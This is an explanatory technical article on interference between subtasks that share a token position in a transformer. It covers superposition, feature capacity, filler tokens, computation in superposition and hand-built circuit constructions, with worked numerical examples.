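# Interference between subtasks that share a token position in a transformer

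## Why might subtasks at one token position disturb each other?

Transformers, the neural networks behind today's large language models, process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer runs all its layers at each place in the sequence, called a token position. At each position it keeps one vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, called the residual stream. The length of this vector is called the width (d in the formulas). Every layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it.

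The vector at each position has a fixed width, and all the results that the network computes at that position have to share it. If a question requires several intermediate results, one may interfere with another. This matters in practice because of filler tokens, tokens without relevant content such as a row of dots between a question and its answer. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers can learn to use such dots to solve problems that they fail to solve without them. One explanation is that the dots give the network more vectors to work in.

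In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) asked large language models questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" They told the models to reply with the number alone, so that no written reasoning could help. The answer takes two lookups (74 for tungsten, 6 for carbon) and one addition (80). The two lookups are independent, but the addition needs both results. A network could do all three subtasks at the last position before the answer, or it could look up tungsten at one position, look up carbon at another, and add the numbers at a third.

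### How results move through a transformer

The residual stream at position i, written $x_i$, starts as a vector for the token itself. Each layer then changes it twice, by addition. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, give the equations, which look like this without the layer indices and a rescaling step:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\, x_j W^h_{OV}$$

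$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + g(x_i W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

The first line is attention, which moves information between positions. Each attention head h has a weight $a^h_{ij}$ that sets how much position i takes from position j, and a learned matrix $W^h_{OV}$ that determines what the head copies. Because j ≤ i, a position can read only from itself and earlier positions.

The second line is the feed-forward block. It multiplies the stream by a learned matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function g to each of the resulting numbers (the neurons), and maps them back into the stream. Only $x_i$ appears in this line, so the block processes each position separately. If the network looks up tungsten at position 20 and carbon at position 21, the two lookups cannot interfere with each other in a feed-forward block, and position 20 can affect position 21 only through attention.

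Attention also limits when information can move between positions. A head reads the other streams as the previous layer left them, so the number 74 must be at position 20 before a later layer can copy it elsewhere. Extra positions therefore add vectors but not layers. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*, a LessWrong post, compares filler tokens to larger layers and written reasoning to additional layers.

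DeepSeek V3, one of the models that Brauer and colleagues studied, has 61 layers and a stream with 7,168 dimensions. At each token position, the stream carries not only the two small numbers but also whatever else the network has worked out about the text there. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) argue that demand for this space should be very high. A single feed-forward layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer network, the stream has received the output of 100 times as many neurons as it has dimensions. They compare the dimensions to memory or bandwidth because what a layer adds stays there until another layer removes it. They also saw hints that some neurons and attention heads erase older content, so the memory may be partly reusable.

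### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property that the network represents as a direction in the residual stream, for instance "one of the addends is 74". It is active when its value is not zero. Suppose the features have values $f_1, f_2, \dots$ and directions $W_1, W_2, \dots$ of length one. The stream is then the sum $h = \sum_k f_k W_k$, and a later layer can read feature i by taking the dot product of h with $W_i$:

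$$W_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{k \ne i} f_k\,(W_i \cdot W_k)$$

The first term is the value the layer should get. The sum after it is interference, the error that other active features cause because their directions overlap with $W_i$. If the directions for 74 and 6 have a dot product of 0.1 and both features have the value 1, the layer reads each as 1.1. Every further active feature adds another term to the sum, positive or negative.

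Features add no error to one another if their directions are at right angles, but a vector of width d has room for only d such directions. A network that represents more than d features has to let some directions overlap, which is called superposition. This can work well because most features are inactive most of the time. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), text about the Eiffel Tower seldom calls for features of quantum physics, so the features for these two topics can share directions with little error. A nonlinear function can also filter out small errors by treating every value under some threshold as zero.

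*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes the smallest possible case, in which a network represents two features in a single dimension. The network assigns +1 to one feature and −1 to the other. When only one is active, the sign shows which one. When both are active at full strength, they add up to zero, so the vector is the same as when neither is active.

This case shows why it matters how many features are active *at once*. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes alternating from simultaneous interference. In alternating interference, feature A is active and B is not, and the network must avoid mistaking A for a weak B. A threshold mostly prevents this mistake. In simultaneous interference, both are active, and the network must register both without reading either at double strength. A threshold helps much less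 with this. If each feature is active with a small probability p, independently of the other, the chance of alternating interference grows in proportion to p and that of simultaneous interference in proportion to p². Simultaneous interference therefore almost never occurs between rare features, and training puts little pressure on the network to guard against it. But someone can cause it deliberately by asking a question that requires two lookups.

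### Storing and calculating

Much of the above concerns storage, where the network already has the number 74 and keeps it in the stream until the addition. Gurnee and colleagues call this representational superposition, because the network compresses features it has already computed into fewer dimensions and recovers them later. The dot products between the features' directions directly measure the interference, which is low when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

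In computational superposition, a layer calculates more features than it has neurons, so each neuron takes part in many calculations. Getting from "tungsten" to 74 is one such calculation, and getting from 74 and 6 to 80 is another. If both lookups happen at one position in the same layer, they may use some of the same neurons, and the nonlinear function then acts on a mixture of the two inputs. Gurnee and colleagues expect considerably more interference when features are calculated in superposition than when they are only stored that way, and add that how computational superposition works is not well understood.

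The toy models show that such calculation is possible. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 inputs, which takes two neurons per input to do exactly. When nonzero inputs were rare enough, the network covered more inputs than it had neurons, with some error. In the tungsten question, a position might have plenty of room to store both 74 and 6 but still be bad at looking them up at the same time.

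### The argument in five premises

The LessWrong post *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* has a short version of the argument: a model that isn't wide enough to handle all the sub-problems in one pass can spread them over filler positions and then combine the results. Written out in full, it needs five premises:

1. Intermediate results occupy directions in a vector of limited width.
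2. The more features are active at once, the noisier each readout.
3. In real models this noise is large enough to cause errors.
4. Spreading subtasks over several positions lowers the number of features active at each.
5. This helps even if those positions exchange nothing.

If all five premises are true, a model that gets the tungsten question wrong when it does the lookups at one position could get it right by doing them at two positions that never read from each other. But any one of the premises could be false even if the others are true, so each needs its own evidence.

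**Premise 1** follows largely from the architecture, but its claim about "directions" is still a hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues expect linear representation to be widespread and consider other encodings possible but inefficient. If a network erases each result as soon as it has used it, the limit applies only to results it needs at the same time.

**Premise 2** has support from toy models. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) found that a toy model's error grows with the number of active features and shrinks with extra width. But this result describes typical features, and the subtasks of one problem are not a random sample. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features always appear together, training arranged those features at nearly right angles, even though the network as a whole was in superposition. When the toy networks had too little room for this, they merged the features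 instead. A language model that often had to hold two addends during training might also have learned nearly perpendicular directions for them, in which case the second addend would barely disturb the first. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks.

General evidence about superposition gives the least support to **Premise 3**. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that large language models show strong superposition and that their loss falls with width roughly as a toy model predicts. A survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), argues that these measurements concern the output head, the final matrix that turns the stream into scores for the next token, and do not identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network. Even a full explanation of the loss would tell us little about two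 lookups at one position. Behavioural tests are more relevant but hard to interpret. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that a second task can reduce how far a model counts correctly, but could not determine whether the two tasks competed for a shared resource or interfered in some other way.

**Premise 4** assumes that different positions do different work, which may not hold for filler tokens. *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out that two neighbouring dots receive almost the same input. Only their position distinguishes them. Unless the network uses that difference to work on tungsten at one dot and carbon at the next, it repeats the same work at both, and each residual stream carries as many subtasks as before.

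The work might instead already be spread across positions. A reader suggested in a comment under the same post that a model given a list of cities probably looks up each country while reading the names. In the same way, a network could find 74 at the token "tungsten" and 6 at the token "carbon", before it reaches any dots. Extra positions would then have little crowding to relieve. Brauer and colleagues found the two addends most clearly at different dots, which fits premise 4 but does not show that crowding was the problem beforehand.

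**Premise 5** is easy to misread as a claim that the positions can work in complete isolation. They can't. Spreading the work may involve three kinds of passing, all of which attention carries out:

- *Distribution* runs from the question to the working positions. The position that looks up tungsten must receive the information that the question is about tungsten.
- *Exchange* runs among the working positions, as when the position for carbon reads the 74 that another position has found.
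- *Collection* runs from the working positions to the answer position, which must receive both 74 and 6.

Premise 5 is only that the working positions don't need to exchange information. This is plausible for the tungsten question, because neither lookup uses the other's result. It is much less plausible for another question that Brauer and colleagues used, the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. The second step there starts from the result of the first, so the network must either do both steps at one position or pass the capital's name from one working position to another. When Brauer and colleagues measured attention in DeepSeek V3, the filler positions attended to one another as well as to the question. This shows that the positions exchange information, but not that the answer depends on it.

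Spreading the lookups over several positions and then collecting their results has drawbacks. Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transmission*, attribute many failures of language models on long inputs to limits on how much information attention heads can pass on accurately. If this is the main constraint, spreading the lookups makes it worse because the heads have to pass on more information. Spreading can also protect only the lookups from each other. Once the answer position has read 74 and 6, the addition still has to work with two numbers in the same vector.

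## How much does it cost to hold several results at once?

According to premise 2, readouts get noisier as more features become active. The increase depends on how much the features' directions overlap. Random directions are the easiest case to calculate, and they give a baseline for judging a trained network.

When a later layer reads feature i, the error is the interference term $\sum_{j \ne i} f_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)$, where every direction has length one. Inactive features have $f_j = 0$, so only the active ones contribute. If the directions are random, each overlap $W_i \cdot W_j$ is as likely to be positive as negative. If we rotate the axes so that $W_i$ points along the first one, the overlap is the first coordinate of $W_j$. The squares of all d coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/d, which is therefore the variance of the overlap. If k other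 features are active, each with the value 1, their variances add up to k/d, and the noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{k/d}$.

Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, derives the same variance and proves that the interference exceeds t in either direction with probability at most $2e^{-dt^2/2k}$, so large errors are rare. When the values differ, each active feature contributes the square of its value to the variance, so one feature with the value 3 adds as much variance as nine with the value 1. The rescaling step inside a transformer doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio, because it multiplies signal and noise by the same factor.

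### A worked example

Suppose a stream has 4,096 dimensions and a million possible features. Active features have the value 1, and a later layer counts a feature as present if its reading is above 0.5. An inactive feature should have a reading of 0, so the layer wrongly counts it as present whenever interference raises the reading above 0.5.

| Active features | Standard deviation of the noise | Distance to the threshold, in standard deviations | Expected false readings |
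|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 0.095 | 5.3 | 0.07 |
| 38 | 0.096 | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| 74 | 0.134 | 3.7 | 100 |

The last column is the chance of crossing the threshold, multiplied by a million, assuming the noise is normally distributed. In simulations with up to 4,096 features and 512 dimensions, Vompa found that this approximation was close to the observed failure rate once failures were rare.

Doubling the number of active features from 37 to 74 raises the noise by only 41%, but it multiplies the number of false readings by about 1,400. The number of features the network can represent matters far less. It doesn't affect the noise in any one readout, and raising it from one million to ten million would still give only 0.7 false readings with 37 active features. Missed features are not much of a problem with either 37 or 74 active, since at most 74 can be missed and the expected number is below 0.01.

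A second subtask can therefore raise the expected number sharply, but only if it brings enough active features with it. The jump from 0.07 to 100 assumes that it doubles the number of active features at that position. If it adds only one feature, for the second addend, the expected number rises from 0.07 to 0.1. The jump also depends on the model's width. With DeepSeek V3's 7,168 dimensions, it would come between roughly 65 and 130 active features. The formula doesn't determine whether a real token position has enough active features to be past the jump.

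### What training does when space is short

In their toy models, Elhage and colleagues let training choose the directions. Their data were lists of numbers, one for each feature. Each number was zero with a fixed probability, called the sparsity, and otherwise a random value between 0 and 1. The network compressed the list x into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then tried to reconstruct it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T W x + b)$$

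ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is the bias, a learned offset for each feature. Multiplying by $W^T$ reads every feature along its own direction. Training minimised the squared error, with each feature's error weighted by its importance.

In one experiment, the network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented the five most important ones at right angles and dropped the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them along overlapping directions, beginning with the less important ones. Networks with 20 dimensions and 80 features behaved similarly. A version without the ReLU represented only the most important features, however sparse the data.

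The worked example shows why the ReLU makes such a difference. With 37 active features, each readout has an error with variance 37/4,096, and the squared errors of the million readouts add up to about 9,000. A network that returned zero for everything would have a total squared error of only 37. Setting every readout below 0.5 to zero reduces the 9,000 to about 0.35. The toy model has a similar filter. Its ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias also removes small positive interference, but the bias lowers the readouts of active features too.

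The ReLU filter does little to reduce interference between features that are active at the same time. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the example of three features in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so each pair of directions has a dot product of −1/2. If one feature is active, the ReLU removes the negative readings of the other two and recovery is exact. If two are active at full strength, each reads as 1/2. If all three are active at full strength, they cancel and the vector is zero, the same as when none is active, so no later computation can recover them.

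A dropped feature causes no interference, but later layers can't read it at all. In the smallest toy models, the optimal solution switched abruptly between dropping a feature, letting it share a dimension and giving it its own dimension. When a language model gets a question that needs two lookups wrong, the intermediate result might therefore be noisy, or the model might never have represented it in a usable form, and the final answer looks the same either way.

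Researchers describe how a network has divided its space with a quantity called *feature capacity*:

$$C_i = \frac{(W_i \cdot W_i)^2}{\sum_j (W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension it receives. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1, two features in opposite directions have 1/2 each, and three features evenly spaced in a plane have 2/3 each. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. In the paper's toy model, the most important features receive a full dimension, the least important receive nothing, and those in between may share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* adds that sharing helps in that model only if the features take extreme values more often than they would under a normal distribution, which sparse features often do.

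Capacity is a poor predictor of errors at a particular position. In the worked example, a million features share 4,096 dimensions, so the average capacity is at most about 0.004. That figure stays the same when the number of active features rises from 37 to 74, even though false readings go from being rare to numbering a hundred.

### How the cost depends on the way results are read

In the worked example, specifying which 74 of a million features are active takes about 1,100 bits, well under one bit per dimension. Storage is limited by the need for a later layer to recover the values with a simple operation, rather than by the amount of information.

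Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how wide a layer must be for a fixed linear map, with one reading direction per feature, to read every combination of k active features accurately. They proved that a width proportional to k² log m is enough, where m is the number of possible features, and that no arrangement works with much less. Earlier work on *compressed sensing*, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, had shown that a more elaborate decoder needs far less width.

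| Way of reading | What it has to read | Width that suffices, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Every combination of k active features | k² log m |
| One linear map | One combination fixed in advance, with high probability | k log m |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k active features | k log(m/k) |

The first two rows differ because of the signs of the overlaps. In the worked example, a typical overlap is 1/64. If 37 active features each overlap with the same reading direction by that amount and with the same sign, the overlaps add up to 37/64, or 0.58, which crosses the threshold. Many such sets exist among a million features, and a guarantee for every combination has to cover them. In a set fixed before the random directions are drawn, positive and negative overlaps mostly cancel, so the sum grows with the square root of k instead of k.

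For 37 active features, Vompa's bound gives about 5,700 dimensions to keep every error below 0.5 with 99% probability. The construction that Garg and colleagues use would need about 300,000 to keep errors that small for every combination of 37 features, though a better construction might need fewer. A language model could need any number between these. Most text doesn't contain the worst combinations, but the feature directions aren't independent of which features occur together, because training fits them to the data.

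A layer can also read a feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. Garg and colleagues point out that interference depends on the overlap between one feature's reading direction and the other features' storage directions. In the earlier example, the directions for 74 and 6 had a dot product of 0.1, so each feature read as 1.1. If the layer reads 74 along a direction at right angles to the storage direction for 6, and scales it suitably, the error disappears. This works for a few features at a time, but it doesn't avoid the k² requirement, which already allows for separate reading directions.

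Adding a bias and a ReLU doesn't solve this either. If a feature's readout is higher in one combination where the feature is inactive than in another where it is active, no threshold can separate the two cases. This is consistent with the toy models, where the ReLU helped a great deal, because they were trained for low average error on typical inputs, while the proof covers every input.

Sparse optimisation needs less width because it treats the features together. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the vector h. Once it has found the active features, it can account for the interference they cause, whereas a linear map leaves that interference in its output. But the search usually takes many steps, while a neuron in a feed-forward block only applies a linear reading followed by a nonlinear function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can carry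 out some iterative decoding methods, but calls the link between this theory and language models speculative. If a model did decode this way, it would have to use layers for the iterations, and adding token positions doesn't add layers.

### Subtasks that have their own subspaces

The main objection to all these estimates is that trained directions need not be random. Training can barely reduce the total squared overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives a lower bound on that total for any set of unit vectors, and with a million features in 4,096 dimensions, random directions exceed it by less than half a percent. But training can change which pairs overlap. If every feature of one subtask is orthogonal to every feature of another, the two subtasks add no error to each other, however many features are active. The overlap then falls on pairs that seldom or never occur together.

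Small transformers do learn such arrangements. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, generated training sequences from five independent hidden processes. At each step, every process emitted a symbol, and the five symbols together determined one of 432 tokens. The tokens didn't reveal that there were five processes, but predicting them well required tracking all five at every position. A single record of the processes' combined state would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate records need 10 in total, two for each process.

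In a trained four-layer transformer with a width of 120, about 10 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in activations, and the five processes occupied orthogonal subspaces. The result was similar at a width of 480, where the joint record would have fitted easily. The network therefore held five intermediate results at one token position with no sign of interference between them. However, the training data rewarded this unusually strongly because all five processes ran in every sequence, whereas a language model rarely has to hold, for example, two atomic numbers at once.

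Whether subtasks fit into separate subspaces is first a matter of adding up dimensions. If the results of subtask s vary in $r_s$ dimensions, they fit when

$$\sum_s r_s \le d - r_0$$

where $r_0$ is the number of dimensions that the rest of the stream's content needs for itself. The sum is small if each subtask has few possible results. There are 118 known elements, so a subspace with a separate direction for every atomic number takes 118 dimensions. Two of these, one per addend, take 236 of the 7,168 dimensions in DeepSeek V3.

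Subtasks with many possible features gain nothing from separation. Suppose the network in the worked example splits its 4,096 dimensions equally between two subtasks, each with half a million possible features. With 37 features active in each half, the noise variance is 37/2,048, the same as 74/4,096 without the split, and the expected number of false readings is again about 100. If only one subtask is running, the split raises the expected number of false readings from 0.07 to about 50. Reserving space for a second subtask therefore takes few dimensions when its list of possible results is short and many when the list is long.

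The results should also be independent of each other, given the text so far. Shai and colleagues prove that storing them in separate subspaces then loses no information needed for prediction. If the results are still correlated, separate subspaces leave out the relation between them. When the researchers made their processes slightly dependent, the transformers still learned separate subspaces early in training and only later used more dimensions to recover the missing information. The atomic numbers of two arbitrarily chosen elements have no such relation, so the tungsten question meets this condition.

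Finally, a network learns to keep the results apart only if doing so lowers its training loss, and on ordinary text, letting them overlap may lower the loss instead. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained networks like the toy model above to compress lists of which words occurred in Wikipedia passages, using far fewer dimensions than the 10,000 words in the vocabulary. When space was tight, or when training penalised large weights, the networks gave related words similar directions. "December" then added to the reading for "Christmas", and this interference usually improved the reconstruction because the two words often occur together.

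The same overlap is harmful when a combination is unusual. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to read correctly without help from familiar pairings. Questions that combine two unrelated lookups are closer to this case. If elements with similar properties have similar directions, one element could push the network towards the wrong number for another, unless the network keeps first and second addends in different subspaces.

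For the tungsten question, there is little reason to expect that storing 74 and 6 together would exhaust a residual stream several thousand dimensions wide. Two small subspaces would be enough, and even with random directions, one extra feature adds little noise. An error is more likely if each lookup activates many other features, or if the model never learned to represent the two addends separately. Calculating the numbers also takes resources beyond those needed to store them.

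## Does computing on several things at once cost more than storing them?

A layer that calculates new features in shared neurons adds errors of its own, and the next layer has to calculate with the results.

Interference depends on how many calculations a network is able to do, such as all the lookups it has learned, and on how many it is doing at one token position for the current question. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, so moving the carbon lookup to another position lowers only the second number. The case for spreading subtasks across positions therefore depends on how much interference comes from running calculations at the same time.

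### A layer that computes every pair

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) designed a feed-forward layer that computes the AND of every pair of m input features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and at most s of them are 1 at once. The AND of a pair is 1 if both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. One neuron per pair can compute this exactly as ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), but 1,000 features would then need 499,500 neurons.

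Their layer needs far fewer. Each neuron connects with weight 1 to a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{ReLU}(\text{number of active inputs in the subset} - 1)$$

To read the AND of two features, a later layer averages all the neurons that connect to both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1, and so does the average. If only one is active, the average should be 0, but any of these neurons that also connects to another active feature fires falsely. If neither is active, a neuron fires only when it connects to two other active features, which is less likely. All these errors raise the average, so they can cause false positives but not false negatives.

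Suppose the layer has 4,096 neurons for 1,000 inputs, and every pair of inputs shares 16 neurons. Any other input connects to each of those 16 with a probability of 1/16. If a later layer counts an AND as true when the average is at least 0.5, the expected number of errors is:

| Active inputs | True ANDs | Expected false ANDs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 37 |

Adding a second subtask with two more active inputs raises this layer's errors from almost none to dozens. In the storage example, 4,096 dimensions could hold 37 active features out of a million before false readings became likely. Here errors become likely at three active inputs, even though there are only half as many possible outputs as there were features in that example. A more carefully designed layer could do better, though, and few tasks need the AND of every pair.

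The table also shows a second problem. If two subtasks have two active inputs each, only two of the six true ANDs are useful. The other four combine inputs from different subtasks. They are correct, but they share dimensions with the useful results and interfere with reading them. Hänni and colleagues' bound on the interference among the outputs therefore grows in proportion to s, while the noise from storage grows only with the square root of s.

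Hänni and colleagues prove that the following widths are enough, where ε is the largest error allowed in a reading:

| Task | Sufficient width, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| ANDs of all pairs, each input on its own dimension | 1/ε² |
| ANDs of all pairs, inputs in superposition | √m/ε² |
| Many successive layers of m simple logical operations | m^(2/3) s² |

The second row follows their theorem, although the paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for that case.

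The logarithmic factors are large at realistic sizes. In the proof for the first row, a neuron connects to each input with probability log² m/√d, where m is the number of inputs and d is the number of neurons. For 1,000 inputs and natural logarithms, this probability falls to 1/16 only at about 580,000 neurons, which is more than one neuron for every pair of inputs. The theorem describes how the required number of neurons grows for very large m, so it can't be used to calculate how many a particular model needs.

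### Removing errors between layers

If a layer's inputs are slightly wrong, its outputs will be worse, and over many layers the error could grow exponentially. Hänni and colleagues prevent this with error-correction layers. Each of these layers reads each feature and writes it as +1 or −1 to a small random set of neurons. It then rounds every neuron to the nearest whole number between −2 and 2. If noise has moved a neuron by less than a third, rounding removes the noise completely.

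Rounding fails if the noise is larger than that, or if three or more active features add up on one neuron to a value outside the range. Both are more likely when more features are active. The s² in the third row of the table reflects this, since going from two active features to four quadruples the width in the theorem. A narrower network might also work.

Error correction also uses up layers, because a correcting layer follows every calculating layer. If the two strictly alternated, a 61-layer model would have about 30 layers left for calculation.

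Hänni and colleagues cite follow-up experiments on GPT-2 small, an early language model, in which small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the output. They call this weak evidence for an error-correcting mechanism.

### How many functions the weights can hold

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, asked how wide a network must be to compute m′ features, each the AND of two inputs. Unlike the layer described above, their network has to compute the ANDs of a specific list of input pairs, in order. They wanted one architecture that could handle any such list, given the right weights.

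The lower bound comes from a counting argument. Different lists need different weights, so the weights must contain enough information to identify one list among all possible ones, which takes on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits and the network consists of a fixed number of square weight matrices, its width must be at least proportional to √(m′ log m′). The same bound holds if the network gives wrong answers on a limited fraction of inputs. Storing the outputs takes a width of only about log m′ when few of them are active, so computing them takes exponentially more width than storing them.

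For example, a list of a million ANDs over 2,000 inputs takes about 20 million bits. At 8 bits per weight, this would fill a square matrix about 1,600 wide. Storing the million outputs along random directions would take about 300 dimensions if two are active at once. The gap between computing and storing is large in theory but could be moderate at this size. A deeper network could also divide the weights among more layers, so *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* states the result for networks of fixed depth.

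The lower bound applies even when only two inputs are active, and even to a task without any logic, in which the network only reorders its input features. The bound comes from the information the weights must hold rather than from inputs being active at the same time. The exponential gap therefore concerns how much a network can learn, and it doesn't imply that two lookups at one position interfere with each other. Adding positions doesn't raise this limit, because every position uses the same weights.

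The all-pairs layers of Hänni and colleagues can be narrower than this bound without contradicting it because they treat all pairs alike, so their weights don't have to specify which pairs are useful. The later layer that picks out the useful pairs has to contain that information.

Adler and Shavit also built a network that nearly reaches their lower bound. It gives each desired AND its own random set of neurons and sends both inputs to that set. With a bias of −1, the neurons are positive only if both inputs are active. The network then averages over the set and thresholds the result to remove noise from overlapping sets. This works well when each input appears in few ANDs. Inputs that appear in many would activate too many sets, so the network handles them in other ways, including with the reusable random subsets from the earlier construction.

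With at most two active inputs, the network needs a constant number of layers and a width proportional to √m′ log m′, and it makes no errors. For v active inputs, the required width grows by a factor of order v·2^v·log m. Going from two active inputs to four multiplies v·2^v by 8, and going from four to eight multiplies it by another 32.

The lower bound doesn't grow with v, so the exponential growth may be a property of this particular design. If it were unavoidable, simultaneous activity would take enormous resources. The construction with error-correction layers needs only a factor of s², although it starts from a greater width and can fail on a negligible fraction of inputs.

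### Many small networks inside a large one

A lookup probably takes more than one AND. To model longer calculations, suppose a large network with N neurons per layer has to contain T small networks, or *circuits*, each with w neurons per layer. Together the circuits have more neurons than the large network, so they have to share neurons. On any input, only z of the T circuits run. All the networks are stacks of feed-forward layers without attention or a residual stream.

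The large network represents each circuit neuron by several of its own neurons and reads its value by averaging them. Two circuits may share some of these neurons, and errors then develop in two steps:

1. Signals from running circuits leak into inactive circuits that share neurons with them. Each running circuit adds an error with variance of about w/N, so the total variance is zw/N.
2. In the next layer, the weights of the inactive circuits process this leaked signal, and some of it leaks back into the running circuits. There are about T inactive circuits, each contributing a fraction w/N of its own error, so the variance is now T · (w/N) · (zw/N).

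The second kind of error accumulates in the running circuits. In layer ℓ, from the second layer onward, its typical size relative to the signal is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{(\ell-1)\,z\,T\,w^2}{N^2}}$$

The formula contains both the number of circuits stored and the number running. Even a circuit that runs alone receives noise, because its own signal leaks into the stored circuits and back. If two circuits are running at one position, moving one of them to another position reduces the other's error by only 29%, though that could be enough to prevent a mistake if the error was close to a threshold.

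The noise estimate for an early version of this construction was correct for one layer but not for several. That version did nothing to stop errors from passing from one inactive circuit to the next, so they grew by a factor of about √(Tw/N) per layer. This factor is above 1 when the circuits have more neurons in total than the large network, so the noise soon exceeds the signal.

The corrected version confines each circuit to a small share of the neurons and lets any two circuits share at most one of the large neurons that represent a given circuit neuron. It also requires inactive circuits not to respond to small inputs. Neurons that no running circuit uses then stay at zero, and noise can pass only through the few neurons in use. The construction also changes which circuits share neurons from layer to layer, so that the same pairs don't keep interfering with each other.

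To keep even the worst errors below the signal, the number of stored circuits can be at most about

$$T_{max} \approx \frac{N^2}{z^2 w^2}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. This number grows with the square of the width, whereas the number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially. The z² means that a network designed to run any two of its circuits at once can hold about a quarter as many as one that runs a single circuit.

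### A test with weights set by hand

Such formulas leave out constants, so researchers tested the construction in a network whose weights they set by hand. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector by its own fixed angle, once per layer for five layers. It also carried a switch that was 1 if the circuit was running and 0 if not. The main test put 557 circuits with four neurons each into layers of 1,000 neurons, so together the circuits had 2.2 times as many neurons as the network.

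The average circuit did better than guessing for three of the five rotations, or four if only one circuit was running. The results for the worst circuit depended more strongly on how many were running:

| Circuits running at once | Rotations until at least one circuit did no better than guessing |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 |

The errors also grew faster from layer to layer than the formula predicted. Once the noise was large enough to turn on the switches of inactive circuits, those circuits started processing noise, which turned on more switches. The formula doesn't cover this breakdown because it assumes that inactive circuits stay inactive.

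Theory and experiment agreed only when Tw²/N² was below roughly 0.004. With 1,000 neurons per layer (N) and four per circuit (w), this allows 250 circuits (T). That is few enough for each circuit to have its own neurons, without any superposition. If the same limit holds at 10,000 neurons per layer, it would allow 25,000 circuits, which would need ten times as many neurons as the layer has if they didn't share any.

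The test is the most direct evidence here that running several calculations at once causes problems, but it probably overstates them for language models. It used a general design rather than one suited to rotations, and it didn't correct errors in the rotating vectors. The 557 circuits were also unrelated, while many lookups in a language model could share neurons. For example, "tungsten" and its symbol "W" both lead to 74, so the two lookups don't need separate neurons for the answer.

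### Running one circuit without any noise

Some researchers doubt that designs with noise in the intermediate layers are a good guide, because later layers can greatly amplify small errors and the constants are hard to calculate. They prefer constructions that make no errors under stated conditions. One such design divides the N neurons of a layer into N/w blocks and assigns each circuit a pair of blocks. The data alternates between the two blocks from layer to layer, and a large negative bias keeps every other block at zero. Because each ordered pair of blocks can have its own weights, the network can hold N²/w² circuits and run any one of them exactly.

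The design needs two extra layers to load and unload the data, and some extra neurons to keep track of the two blocks. A test of a closely related version fitted 16,384 circuits of eight neurons each into a layer of 1,280 neurons, so the circuits had about a hundred times as many neurons in total as the layer. The test covered only single layers, but the output has the same format as the input, so layers can follow one another.

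The main objection is that the input must already specify which circuit should run. A language model would have to work this out from the text, possibly with errors. The design also handles only one circuit at a time. If two circuits ran together, one circuit's data would also pass through the connections that belong to other pairs of blocks and arrive in the second circuit's block at full strength.

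A network can avoid this by splitting the layer into two halves that don't connect and storing every circuit in both. Any two circuits can then run at once without errors, but each half has only a quarter as many pairs of blocks, so the network can hold only a quarter as many circuits. This is the same z² reduction as in the noisy construction. A network could also store the circuits in two successive groups of layers and run one circuit after the other, but this requires more layers.

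Using two token positions avoids both drawbacks. Each position applies the full set of weights to its own data, so each can run any of the N²/w² circuits exactly, and the two don't have to exchange anything during the calculation. At least for this design, splitting two independent subtasks across two positions removes their interference entirely, provided each position receives the right input and a later position can collect both results.

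### Why a successful probe doesn't show use

A probe is a method that reads a chosen quantity from a network's activations. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights already lets a probe read the AND of every pair of features, which is whether both are active at a position. Reading this combination with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network calculated it for later use.

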